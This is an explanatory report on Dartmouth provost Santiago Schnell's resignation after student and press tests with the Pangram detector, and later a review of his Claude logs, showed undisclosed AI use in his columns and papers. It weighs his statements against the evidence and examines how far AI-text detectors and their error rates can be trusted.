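# The resignation of Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell over undisclosed AI use in his writing

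## What happened at Dartmouth, and what had Schnell said about AI before?

Dartmouth College announced the resignation of its provost, Santiago Schnell, on October 28, 2026. A faculty-led committee had found that he used AI to alter a chemistry article and a Washington Post guest column about students cheating with AI, without making the disclosure the publishers' rules required. In *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Dartmouth President Sian Beilock quoted the committee's conclusion that Schnell "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and wrote that resigning was his own decision. Schnell had said that the column came from his own thinking and that he used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

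A provost is a university's chief academic officer. Dartmouth's provost is also responsible for the budget and oversees the graduate school and the schools of medicine, engineering and business. The provost's office issues the college's rules on students' use of AI, so Schnell's views on AI mattered more on campus than those of most professors who write for newspapers.

ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the two AI systems in this case, are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write and edit on request. People use them to very different degrees. One author asks for a list of typos, another pastes in a draft and accepts some reworded sentences, and a third types in a topic and gets back a finished essay. Readers usually cannot tell from the published text which of these happened. The chat logs, which record the user's requests and the LLM's answers, are much better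 evidence.

Reporters ran Schnell's writing through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that estimates from a text alone whether an LLM produced it. According to the college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth, the company trained Pangram's neural network on separate collections of human and AI documents until it could recognize the differences between them (*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026). The score is a statistical judgment about the prose and indicates how the author worked only through the wording.

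### Schnell's career

Schnell grew up in Caracas, Venezuela, studied biology at the Universidad Simón Bolívar and took a doctorate at Oxford in mathematical biology, which uses equations to describe living systems. Dartmouth singled out his work on enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in the body, when it announced his appointment. The Schnell-Mendoza equation, a tool for measuring how enzymes work, is named partly after him. Researchers also use his model of the polymerase chain reaction, the laboratory technique for copying DNA, to calculate how many cycles an experiment needs.

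After research fellowships at Oxford, he moved to the United States in 2004, first to Indiana University and then, in 2008, to the University of Michigan, where he chaired a physiology department for four years. Notre Dame made him dean of its College of Science in 2021. Garry's *Santiago Schnell, dean of Notre Dame’s College of Science, appointed as provost*, the university's account of his tenure when he left, gives a fair amount of space to his work bringing science to the public. He started a Christmas lecture series and set up a professorship for the public understanding of science. He also wrote for general readers, often on Catholic thought and education.

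Schnell became provost of Dartmouth on July 1, 2025, succeeding the computer scientist David Kotz, and also took faculty appointments in mathematics and at the medical school. He was provost for just under sixteen months.

### AI at Dartmouth

Dartmouth calls itself the birthplace of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at the college, coined the phrase in a 1955 grant proposal for a workshop held on campus the following summer. College leaders often cite this history. In *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth* (2025), James Dobson, who teaches English and was then the provost's special adviser on AI, argued that it gave the college a special obligation to lead, and that Dartmouth was better placed than any other institution to become an "AI-native university". He recommended a partnership with a major AI company, an AI literacy component in every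 degree program, and "AI ambassadors" to help the faculty use the tools. He dated the report June 30, 2025, the day before Schnell started work, so the college's direction on AI was largely set when Schnell arrived, and his part was to carry it out.

The faculty were much less keen. In May 2025 the deans sent a questionnaire to about 700 faculty members, and 292 answered. Dobson sorted them into early adopters (10 to 15%), those who were cautious but open to finding uses for AI (20 to 25%), and those who doubted the benefits and worried about the effect on students' education (about 60%). He presented these as shares of the whole faculty, although most people did not reply and the survey apparently never reached the business school. Still, the faculty as a whole would be enthusiastic only if those who did not reply held very different views from those who did.

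Another 60% figure from the same survey also circulated. The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reported that about 60% of respondents thought it important for students to learn to use generative AI effectively within the next five years. (Generative AI includes LLMs and other systems that produce text, images and other content.) The two findings are compatible, because a professor can dislike what ChatGPT has done to the take-home essay and still expect graduates to need it.

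On November 10, 2025, Schnell told a general faculty meeting about a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The college announced it publicly on December 3. The partnership made Dartmouth the first Ivy League university to introduce AI across the whole institution. It gave the campus access to Claude for Education, a version of Claude for universities, and gave the college Bedrock, an Amazon service for building AI software. Schnell said in an interview with The Dartmouth that the plan had begun to progress in July, the month he took office. He told the paper that AI began at Dartmouth and could be "reborn for the future of education and research" there.

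Some of the anger that followed was about copyright. In September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded without permission to train Claude. More than 130 Dartmouth faculty members, including Beilock, had publications on the settlement list. Katie Hornstein, an art historian with a claim in the settlement, asked whether the company's conduct mirrored the dishonesty that Dartmouth's honor code forbids. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described a 2026 panel at which faculty members interrupted Schnell to complain about secrecy and about AI being pushed into their classrooms. He assured them that nobody had to teach with AI. When asked about the lawsuit, he pointed out that Anthropic had settled without a formal finding of guilt.

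Other professors objected to how the administration had made its decision. Matthew Garcia, who teaches Latin American studies, told The Dartmouth that the administration had ignored shared governance, the principle that faculty and administrators run the college together. Another art historian, Mary Coffey, had heard from members of the faculty's AI group that the administration consulted them only after it had made the decision, and that they only helped shape the message. Her account is second-hand, and members of the group did not answer the paper's questions. The historian Bethany Moreton objected on more basic grounds, saying that learning to think is slow and inefficient and that AI interrupts it. By February 2026, The Boston Globe was covering the dispute. New America's *Dartmouth College Went All-In on AI. Then Came the Tension* (2026) reports that Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst,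 spoke in the Globe of an "arms race" among technology companies to get onto campuses.

The deal also had supporters. Sean Westwood, a government professor who teaches students to use Claude as a programming assistant, thought it would be irresponsible to pretend that future jobs would not require AI. The computer scientist Sarah Preum had students solve a problem on their own, then solve it with an LLM and compare the results.

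The group that Coffey mentioned was Schnell's main channel to the faculty on AI. He introduced it in a November 2025 letter, *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI*. Its sixteen members included Dobson and Susan Brison, a philosopher with serious doubts about AI's social effects. The group was to advise the deans and senior leaders on where AI could help and where, in Schnell's words, "deliberate restraint is essential". In June 2026 it reported that universities had not responded strongly enough to the disruption from AI. It recommended AI literacy for students and faculty and a clear policy in every course, whether the instructor allowed AI or banned it.

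In September 2026, with the controversy over Schnell already under way, Beilock published an essay in The Atlantic titled "Why I Want More AI at Dartmouth". Warner (2026), in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, a column for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, took the essay as a reason to think Schnell's job might be safe.

### The rules for students

Dartmouth's leaders wanted students to learn to use AI but restricted its use in coursework. Kotz (2023), then still provost, told the campus that August that using AI to cheat or plagiarize violated the Academic Honor Principle, Dartmouth's code of academic honesty. More detailed rules took effect in July 2024. Under Dartmouth's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework*, undergraduates may not use generative AI in work they submit unless the instructor expressly permits it. Students with permission must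 still acknowledge what they used, and may face disciplinary action if they don't. If a course's policy is unclear, students must ask.

The guidelines include sample acknowledgments, the mildest of which is for proofreading. In it, an imaginary student says she asked Claude to find typos and grammatical errors and suggest corrections. She names the model and its version, gives the date, and copies out her prompt. Many professional writers would not think that much help worth mentioning. Instructors can set their own terms, but the sample shows how low the college set the threshold for disclosure.

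Graduate students had the same duty to acknowledge or cite AI under Dartmouth's *Guarini School Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*.

The Office of the Provost is responsible for the undergraduate guidelines and last revised them on September 2, 2025, two months after Schnell became provost. They cover coursework, so they did not apply to a guest column in a newspaper. Warner and others later alleged a double standard, but their charge compares what Schnell did with what would get a student into trouble and does not depend on the guidelines applying to him.

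According to Dartmouth's *GenAI & Academic Honor*, Katharine Maguire, who directs the office that handles misconduct, told instructors that reported cases of academic dishonesty had risen from an average of 35 to 75 in the 2024–25 academic year. The spread of AI is one reason. But the college had also made instructors more willing to report cases by adding lighter outcomes alongside the standard two-term suspension. The doubling is therefore a poor measure of how much more students cheated.

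In the fall of 2025, a year before anyone ran Schnell's writing through an AI detector, the same guidance discouraged instructors from using these tools. Educational technologists mostly thought the detectors did more harm than good, because they wrongly flagged human writing and missed a lot of AI writing. Running a student's paper through one without permission would also break Dartmouth's copyright policy.

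### Schnell's earlier statements on AI and cheating

Schnell was no opponent of AI. His worry was about what universities accept as evidence that someone has learned something.

On February 26, 2026, Schnell gave an interview to The Dartmouth Review, a conservative student paper, which published it as *An Interview with Provost Santiago Schnell*. He drew the editors a circle whose inside stood for what humanity knows and whose edge stood for the frontier of knowledge. He told them AI "works pretty well right here in the middle", where the facts are settled. He thought it was no help at the frontier and could do damage there, and that a university should prepare its students to work at that frontier. He proposed small classes in which teachers "interrogated" assignments, so that students had to show the judgment behind their work.

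His fullest treatment of the subject before the Post column was *Repairing the Ruins*, a commentary that the National Catholic Register had published by the end of June 2026. He built it around John Milton's 1644 tract on education. Milton held that language is only an instrument for conveying useful things, and he objected to schools that demanded essays and speeches from children who had not yet read or observed enough to have anything to say. Schnell thought modern universities were still making this mistake by treating polished prose as a sign of understanding. It was always a weak sign, and it is weaker now that an LLM can supply the prose before a student has done any reading or revising.

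Schnell then argued that the point of attending carefully to a text, weighing conflicting evidence and taking responsibility for a claim is the effect on the person who does these things. If a machine did them all flawlessly, the student would be no further along. He therefore considered cheating a lesser problem than what he called "substitution". Academic integrity was a real problem, he wrote, but the deeper one was whether universities would go on defining learning as the production of acceptable work, because under that definition handing the work to a machine just looks efficient. His argument implies, though he did not say so, that a student who lets an LLM write her essay with the instructor's permission may lose as much as one who does it secretly.

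Schnell rejected a blanket ban on AI. He wanted more writing in class, more oral defense of arguments, more seminars on unresolved questions, and laboratory work in which students explain both a result and its limits. He thought it reasonable to require students who used AI to disclose what they asked for, what it returned, which parts they kept or rejected, and why. Dartmouth's sample acknowledgments contain considerably less than this. The purpose was "intellectual ownership", his term for the habit of standing behind one's own thinking.

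It is less clear how much of this he meant to apply to people who are no longer students. He wrote that a professor might use an LLM to prepare discussion questions, a researcher to get through the literature faster, and an administrator to speed up routine writing. In such work the output is what matters, so an argument about the formation of minds is less relevant. But in the same commentary he also warned about professionals who sound informed without having formed a judgment, and about researchers who competently summarize a problem they never saw clearly. An opinion column under a provost's name is hardly routine writing, and readers take it to be his judgment. Nothing in the commentary rules out using ChatGPT to edit such a column. But Schnell argued for disclosure because it keeps people answerable for their own thinking, and it is not obvious that this reason applies only to students.

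The use of AI that Schnell defended for administrators was common. In a 2026 Inside Higher Ed survey, 65 percent of chief academic officers said they used AI to draft messages to faculty, staff or students (cited in Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost's 'AI Dependency' Sparks Backlash*).

That summer Schnell repeated the main points to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. He said AI could challenge people's thinking and speed up research, but it "must be used to enhance our humanity and not erase it". He hoped for smaller classes and more time for professors to spend with individual students. He thought AI was impossible to ignore, and that people could learn what it was good for and where it was terrible by trying it and gathering evidence.

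On August 7, 2026, *AI Poses Opportunities, Risks for Higher Education* (Lyons, 2026) recommended an essay by Schnell as required reading for every professor and administrator. Daniel Lyons, an associate dean who investigates suspected AI misuse at his university, concluded from the essay that better detection would not solve the problem and that universities had to redesign their assessments to find out what was going on in a student's mind.

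### The Washington Post column

Two days later The Washington Post published a guest opinion column by Schnell headlined "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem." Its central proposal, which The Dartmouth quoted, was that a degree should "distinguish what students can do independently" from what they can do with AI.

This goes further than the Register commentary, in which Schnell discussed teaching and assignments but not the degree itself. At present an employer can tell from a degree that a student passed her courses, but not whether she wrote her history papers by herself or with Claude. To certify the two abilities separately, a university would presumably have to test students both with and without AI. The proposal also assumes that AI is staying, since a university that meant to keep it out would have no reason to certify what students can do with it.

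A degree of this sort is only worth something if the university knows which work students did with AI and which they did without it. Supervised writing and oral exams, which Schnell had already recommended, would let the university check the unaided work. For work done with AI, it would depend much more on students being honest about how much the AI had contributed. On August 26, seventeen days after the column appeared, the news outlet Semafor reported that Pangram had labeled the column "100% AI-written". Palmer reported that Schnell called that description inaccurate.

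## How did Schnell's use of AI come to light?

Semafor tested Schnell's column because of a dispute over another column, by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The Wall Street Journal published Druckenmiller's guest column, "Let the Bond Market Speak", on Monday, August 24, 2026. In it, he criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market to hold down interest rates on government debt. The two men had worked together under the financier George Soros, and some people describe Druckenmiller as Bessent's mentor, so the column would have drawn attention no matter how he had written it.

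Readers on social media soon pointed to phrases they thought were typical of an LLM. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) gives the example of Druckenmiller's remark that a high bond yield "isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Other posts shared results from Pangram. *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* (Stein, 2026) reports that when a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS asked Druckenmiller about it, he replied "of course I used AI". He said he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason he uses a calculator for math, and that he wasn't embarrassed by it.

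The Journal stood by Druckenmiller. Paul Gigot, who edits its opinion pages, said the question for him was whether a column "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He said nobody could doubt that the column was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, and he dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors". In *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, Nover (2026) reported for The Washington Post that the Journal had not told readers about the AI when it published the column and added no note after Druckenmiller confirmed its use. The Journal's news reporters work under different rules. In *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, LoGiurato (2026) reported that some of them, along with their union, worried about the precedent.

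People outside the Journal disagreed about whether readers should expect an author's own words. The tech investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" for a public figure to publish an AI-generated piece without saying so in the first sentence. Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosts a Bloomberg podcast, thought that in the long run only the quality of the writing would matter. He pointed out that underlings had long written entire op-eds for prominent people without much controversy. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed the AI, and that the writing wasn't very good.

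Earlier that month, the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had fared worse when readers suspected him of using AI for a guest column in the Financial Times. The paper added a note at the top disclosing that AI had been used to condense a longer draft before submission, and said that its code forbids AI in the writing process. Peck thought Druckenmiller's openness might mark a cultural shift among influential people, but found it unclear whether everyone else could get away with the same thing. Hausmann's case is closer to Schnell's than Druckenmiller's is, since Hausmann and Schnell were both academics who had reportedly used AI on existing text.

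### Semafor's test of 310 columns

On the evening of August 26, Semafor published *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), an analysis of how common such columns were. It reported Pangram's results for 310 guest columns from the preceding month in the Journal, the Post and The New York Times. Pangram estimates how much of a text is AI-generated and labels the whole text as AI if the share is above 80%. It labeled ten of the columns (about 3%) as AI, another 40 as partly AI-generated, and the remaining 260 as human.

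Seventeen of the 50 flagged columns had appeared in the Post and at least 12 in the Times. One of the Times essays was by Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who did not respond to Semafor's request for comment. Albergotti gave no total for the Journal, but it would be 21 if the other two counts are complete. Semafor published its code so that others could repeat the analysis. Albergotti's main finding was that people were still writing the great majority of guest columns, which surprised him. He guessed that the reasons were the poor quality of LLM prose and some fear of embarrassment.

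Schnell's column was one of the ten, with a score of 100%. Semafor found it by testing a month of guest columns, not because anyone suspected him. People were bound to remember his column most, because it was about AI cheating and his office issues Dartmouth's AI rules for students.

The 100% score is an estimate of how much of the column's wording was AI-generated, not the probability that AI was used. It doesn't measure whose ideas the column contains. Druckenmiller's column also scored 100%, although he said he used AI to write it, while Schnell said he used AI to refine an essay he had already written. If both accounts are accurate, different ways of working can produce the same score. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in October mentioned an "AI filter" but reported that Schnell's column "was found to be entirely written by AI", presenting the software's estimate as fact.

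Schnell told Semafor in a statement that he had written the essay from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check for grammatical errors. He added that the piece had been through "multiple rounds of edits by the Post" and that there was evidence that AI detectors are biased against non-native English speakers such as himself.

The point about editing doesn't help him much. Pangram did score a somewhat different text from the one he had submitted, but if the Post's editors worked without AI, their changes should have made the column look more human. The bias is a more serious objection, and Albergotti mentioned Stanford research that supports it.

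In his statement, as Albergotti quoted it, Schnell did not say whether he had told the Post about ChatGPT. The Post's spokesperson would not discuss the 17 flagged columns and referred Semafor to the paper's policy, which requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used AI to create or manipulate a submission. So by the night of August 26, Schnell had acknowledged using ChatGPT on the column, and readers did not have to trust Pangram to know that. They still did not know how much he had used it, or whether he had used it in his other writing.

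### The investigation by The Dartmouth

On September 21, 2026, Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry of The Dartmouth, the student newspaper, published the results of running Pangram on a wider range of Schnell's work. They compared his writing from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The recent group consisted of nine pieces from 2026, with a median score of 96%. According to Palmer, they included the Post column and two academic papers about mathematics, and the rest were apparently opinion pieces. ABC News reported that Pangram labeled the writing from before ChatGPT as human.

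The texts Schnell wrote before ChatGPT's release serve as a control. English was not his first language then either, so if Pangram were simply misclassifying his English as an LLM's, it should have flagged those texts too. His first language alone is therefore a poor explanation for the high scores.

The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. An author's style can change over the years, and a newspaper opinion piece reads differently from a paper on enzymes. The blog post *Credit Where Credit is Due* (The Floating Continent, 2026) suggests that people may pick up an LLM's habits from reading so much of its prose. But it would take a remarkable change of style to move from a human rating to 96% this way, and Schnell did not claim that this had happened. The comparison is fairly good evidence that something about how he wrote had changed, but much weaker evidence of what he did to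 produce the text.

The 96% is a median, the middle score of the nine texts. Five texts therefore scored 96% or higher, and the other four scored 96% or lower, possibly much lower. For example, five texts at 96% and four at 10% would have a median of 96% but an average of about 58%.

Palmer reported the median of 96% as if Pangram had attributed 96% of all the text in the nine pieces to AI. The error may be small. According to The Floating Continent, the student paper found that Pangram had identified all nine works as almost entirely LLM-generated. If so, the average cannot be far below the median, but a reader would need the nine separate scores to confirm this.

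The nine texts were also probably a sample of his writing. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), the committee's report, counted at least 30 published writings since he became provost in July 2025. That count covers a longer period than the students examined, so the two numbers don't conflict, but the median describes only the nine texts.

### Schnell's emails to the student paper

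Schnell had emailed Klee and Pierry a statement on September 18, three days before they published. He wrote that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization" and to make writing more efficient. He said that the ideas, research, structure and drafts were his own, and that he reviewed the final text and took responsibility for it. He described LLMs to the paper as "assistive tools" that did not "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship". He also disputed Pangram's result for the Post column.

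The paper then ran the email itself through Pangram, which scored it "100% AI-written".

Schnell sent a second statement to explain how he had composed the first. He said he "developed the substance and wrote a draft", then used an AI tool to help with language and clarity and accepted "several suggestions (including reworded sentences)". After that he read the email through, made minor changes and sent it. He added that he was fully responsible for any text under his signature. Palmer later described this as using AI "to generate emails", but Schnell had admitted only to using it to edit a draft he had already written.

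Schnell did not deny using AI in any of these statements. From August to September he consistently denied that AI was the author, but his description of the help he got changed. In August he was discussing a single column, and the help sounded minor. By September 18 he was describing a regular practice that extended to organizing a text. He did not say that he had sent out sentences an AI tool had reworded until the follow-up, after the paper had tested his email.

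In one respect, though, he had conceded more in August. He told Semafor that he had used ChatGPT to refine arguments, which can involve changing their substance. In the September email, he said the arguments were his own and that AI had helped only with language and organization. He may have been speaking loosely in August, since people also talk of refining an argument when they only mean putting it more clearly. His statements leave it unclear whether AI improved the Post column's reasoning or only its wording.

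Schnell's statements about structure raise a similar difficulty. He wrote that he determined the structure of his work and also that he used AI to improve its organization. Both can be true if he planned a piece and then let an LLM move some paragraphs around. Establishing how much it moved would require his drafts or chat logs.

The follow-up is the most useful of the three statements because it sets out the steps in order. It also suggests how Schnell and Pangram could both have been roughly right about the Post column, although he was describing an email. Suppose an author drafts an essay, asks an LLM to improve the language, and accepts most of its changes. The LLM may then have written most of the sentences even though the ideas are entirely the author's. The author will feel that the essay is his own, but a detector, which analyzes only the text, may well score it as nearly 100% AI-generated.

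Schnell's word "several" is hard to reconcile with the score of 100%, because a few reworded sentences in an otherwise human email should not score that high if Pangram works as its makers intend. Either Schnell accepted much more from the AI than he implied, or Pangram overestimated the AI's share of that email. The score and his statement don't show which is true, and the committee later relied on other evidence.

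Schnell's defense resembled the one Gigot had offered for Druckenmiller. By Gigot's test, a column is acceptable if the argument is the author's own and the author has the standing to make it. Schnell said the argument was his, and few people have better standing to write about cheating at universities than a provost. But he had submitted his column to the Post, which had a stricter rule for guest writers.

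The Floating Continent's blogger found Schnell's appeal to responsibility unconvincing and argued that he was in effect asking readers not to care how much of an article he wrote, as long as he was willing to sign it. Programmers take responsibility for the software they release without claiming to have written the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. An author could likewise take full responsibility for a text and still say which parts came from an LLM.

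In his National Catholic Register commentary, Schnell had favored asking students for a report of this kind. His follow-up to the student newspaper was partly such a report, but he gave it only after the newspaper had tested his email, and it covered the email, not the column or the academic papers.

Beilock convened the committee on September 25, four days after the article appeared. Its members read the logs of Schnell's Dartmouth Claude account instead of using Pangram, and found that he had used Claude on a research manuscript. He had mentioned only ChatGPT to Semafor.

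## How far can the AI detector's results be trusted?

Until the committee read Schnell's chat logs, the public case against him consisted of Pangram's scores and his own statements. The scores are good evidence that an LLM produced much of the wording in a text, but poor evidence of how the author and the LLM divided the work, which is what Schnell disputed.

### How Pangram works

Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded the company that makes Pangram in 2023, and the detector has since become popular with writers, journalists and academics, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how they trained it. They began with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, when very little LLM text was in circulation. For some of these, they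 had an LLM write a counterpart that closely matched the original's content. They then trained a neural network to tell the human texts from the AI ones. Because the paired texts covered the same subjects, the network had to distinguish them by how they were written.

Most of these examples were too easy to improve the network much. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained detector over the large pool of human documents and picked out the ones it wrongly labeled as AI. They had an LLM write counterparts to those as well, and trained the network again on the harder material. They credit this step with lowering the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI.

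Many earlier detectors measured how predictable a text's words were to an LLM, a quantity called perplexity, and suspected that very predictable text was AI-written. That method wrongly flags the Declaration of Independence, which is highly predictable to LLMs because it is in their training data.

Since version 3, Pangram has also estimated the degree of AI involvement. It splits a long text into passages, called windows, and scores each from 0 to 1 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). On the scale that Masrour, Spero and colleagues introduced in *Pangram 3.3* (May 2026), a score up to 0.25 means human, up to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, up to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI. Users can combine the window results into a percentage for the whole text. For example, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used the percentage of windows not labelled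 human.

Pangram released version 4 of its detector in the summer of 2026. It kept version 3 available until September 30, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), so Semafor and The Dartmouth could have used either version.

### What "100% AI-written" means

A text can score 100% even if a person wrote some of its sentences. Emi and colleagues warn that Pangram can't distinguish human from AI writing in stretches shorter than about 75 words. It would probably have missed a few of Schnell's own sentences if they were scattered through the column.

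Pangram's top category covers text that is "originally human but significantly rewritten or assisted by AI", to the point where the AI is the primary author. Schnell could therefore have drafted the column himself and still received that score, but the score is much harder to reconcile with how little help he described to Semafor. The company counts grammar fixes, new phrasing and readability changes as light assistance, and restructuring or a change of tone as moderate. If ChatGPT only refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, Pangram should have given the column one of those two labels, assuming it can tell light editing from heavy.

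It isn't clear that the detector's results can be trusted. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested AI detection at Notre Dame, Schnell's previous university. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, roughly half from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, refined each abstract and separately wrote a new one from the body of the article. The detector Pangram 3.2 flagged none of the older originals, but it flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after the LLM had refined them. It flagged about 97% of the abstracts that the LLM wrote itself.

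Karr and colleagues asked the LLM for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond proofreading, although they call the refinement light. They also counted an abstract as flagged if it scored at least 0.5, so their results don't show how many refined abstracts would have scored 100% AI. The test does show that abstracts written by humans are often flagged after an LLM rewords them. Karr and colleagues concluded that the scores can't be used to reconstruct the edits or measure how much of the thinking was the author's.

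AI-edited and AI-generated texts do seem to differ in ways a better detector could pick up. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with fully AI-generated ones and with 273,420 texts that LLMs had edited. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and spread their words more evenly. Simple measures of style could distinguish edited texts from generated ones, but were less effective at distinguishing them from human writing. The company says Pangram 4 is better at separating a light polish from full generation, but Karr and colleagues tested the earlier version.

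Even an accurate score for AI editing may not show whether the AI changed most of a text lightly or a smaller part heavily. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of AI editing as the product of its scope (how much of the text the AI touched) and its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). For example, light changes to nearly everything (0.9 × 0.3) give the same total as heavy changes to less than a third of the text (0.3 × 0.9). A score of 100% is less ambiguous, since the detector must have found strong signs of AI almost everywhere. It is still unclear what Schnell gave ChatGPT to start with for his column.

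Two other professors who said they had used AI on their own drafts got lower scores. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) reports a score above 70% for Hausmann's Financial Times column, which he used AI to shorten. The Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova scored 33% for an op-ed partly about applicants using AI to write their admissions essays. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she said she had used AI only to edit it. Two self-reports aren't enough to calibrate a detector, but they are consistent with scores rising as AI does more of the rewriting.

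### How often Pangram is wrong

The most thorough independent audit is from the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four LLMs each wrote a matching set. The two economists then ran everything through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free one. With a cutoff of 0.5, they got these results:

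| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed (range across the four LLMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram did slightly worse on short texts. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the cutoff to each type of text, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.75% for restaurant reviews and 0.08% for news articles, which are closer in length to a newspaper column. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still catch most AI text.

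A perfect result on 1,992 passages is impressive, but the sample is too small to confirm the company's claim of one error in 10,000. The true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, and a sample of that size could still plausibly contain no errors. The bigger limitation for Schnell's case is that each passage was either entirely human or entirely AI. Jabarian and Imas did not test human drafts that an LLM had reworded, and they acknowledged that detectors could not yet tell when in the writing process an author had used an LLM.

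Newer tests on purely human text had results similar to the audit's. The research group Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without a mistake. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 98.2% for Pangram and 90.9% for GPTZero.

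Pangram misses more AI text when someone asks an LLM to imitate a particular writer. Epoch AI gave LLMs five passages by an author to imitate, and Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, including a quarter of the scientific ones. Some of the 260 columns that Pangram labeled human in Semafor's test may therefore contain AI writing.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an older version of Pangram. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI, GPTZero labeled 108 human. GPTZero may be less sensitive to text that an LLM has only edited, as it was in the Notre Dame test, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is right.

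Several people have run Pangram on their own collections of writing from before ChatGPT. The test most relevant to an opinion column is in *The Opinion Section has an AI Problem*, by Froomkin (2026), an Amherst College student. He tested 997 opinion articles that the student newspaper published from 2011 through 2022, and Pangram flagged none. It flagged over 30% of those from the 2025–26 academic year. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* (2026) reports the same pattern for homework in a university communication course. Pangram classified all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT as human.

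These checks may share a flaw, because the company trained Pangram on old human writing from the internet. That training data may have included some of these texts, and some of Schnell's older papers, labeled as human. But this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the clean results, since Pangram also does well on human writing too new to have been in its training data. Froomkin found no likely AI in 373 news articles that the Amherst paper had published since ChatGPT's release, and Pangram rated most of Semafor's columns, which were no more than a month old, as human.

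### What the error rate means for one column

Pangram labeled ten of Semafor's 310 guest columns as AI. If people had written all 310 without any AI, then at the 0.01% false positive rate that a company spokesperson gave Semafor, Pangram would wrongly flag an average of one column in about every 32 batches of this size. At 0.5%, the limit that Jabarian and Imas used, it would wrongly flag an average of 1.55 columns per batch. Ten false flags would be very unlikely at either rate, so most of the ten columns very probably contain a lot of LLM wording.

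The result for any one author on the list is less certain. At the 0.5% rate, one or two of the ten labels would be mistakes, and if nothing else were known, each author would have roughly a 15% chance of having been mislabeled. At 0.01%, that chance falls to about 0.3%. The independent tests are too small to rule out a rate several times higher than the company's.

The calculation also uses one false positive rate for all writing, but the rate varies by genre. Masrour and colleagues give 0.03% for news and 0.49% for poetry. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) explains that errors are more likely in short or formulaic text. The calculation also doesn't cover a column that a person drafted and an LLM reworded. Flagging such a column isn't a false positive in the usual sense, though the label may seem unfair to the author. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses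 the more general problem of using a system's accuracy on a test to judge its output on a particular text.

A run of high scores for one author is stronger evidence than a single flag, even though nine texts by the same person aren't independent trials. Some quirk of Schnell's English could produce a false positive every time, but that is unlikely because the detector labeled his older texts human-written. The student reporters also tested material that Semafor hadn't. If Semafor's result had been a fluke, there would have been no reason to expect high scores for the rest of his recent writing.

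The scores for the two papers about mathematics are probably the least reliable in that run. Masrour and colleagues say dense equations and reference sections are more likely to cause false positives, and they recommend plain text over PDFs. Unless the reporters removed the equations and references first, those scores deserve less weight than the scores for Schnell's opinion pieces.

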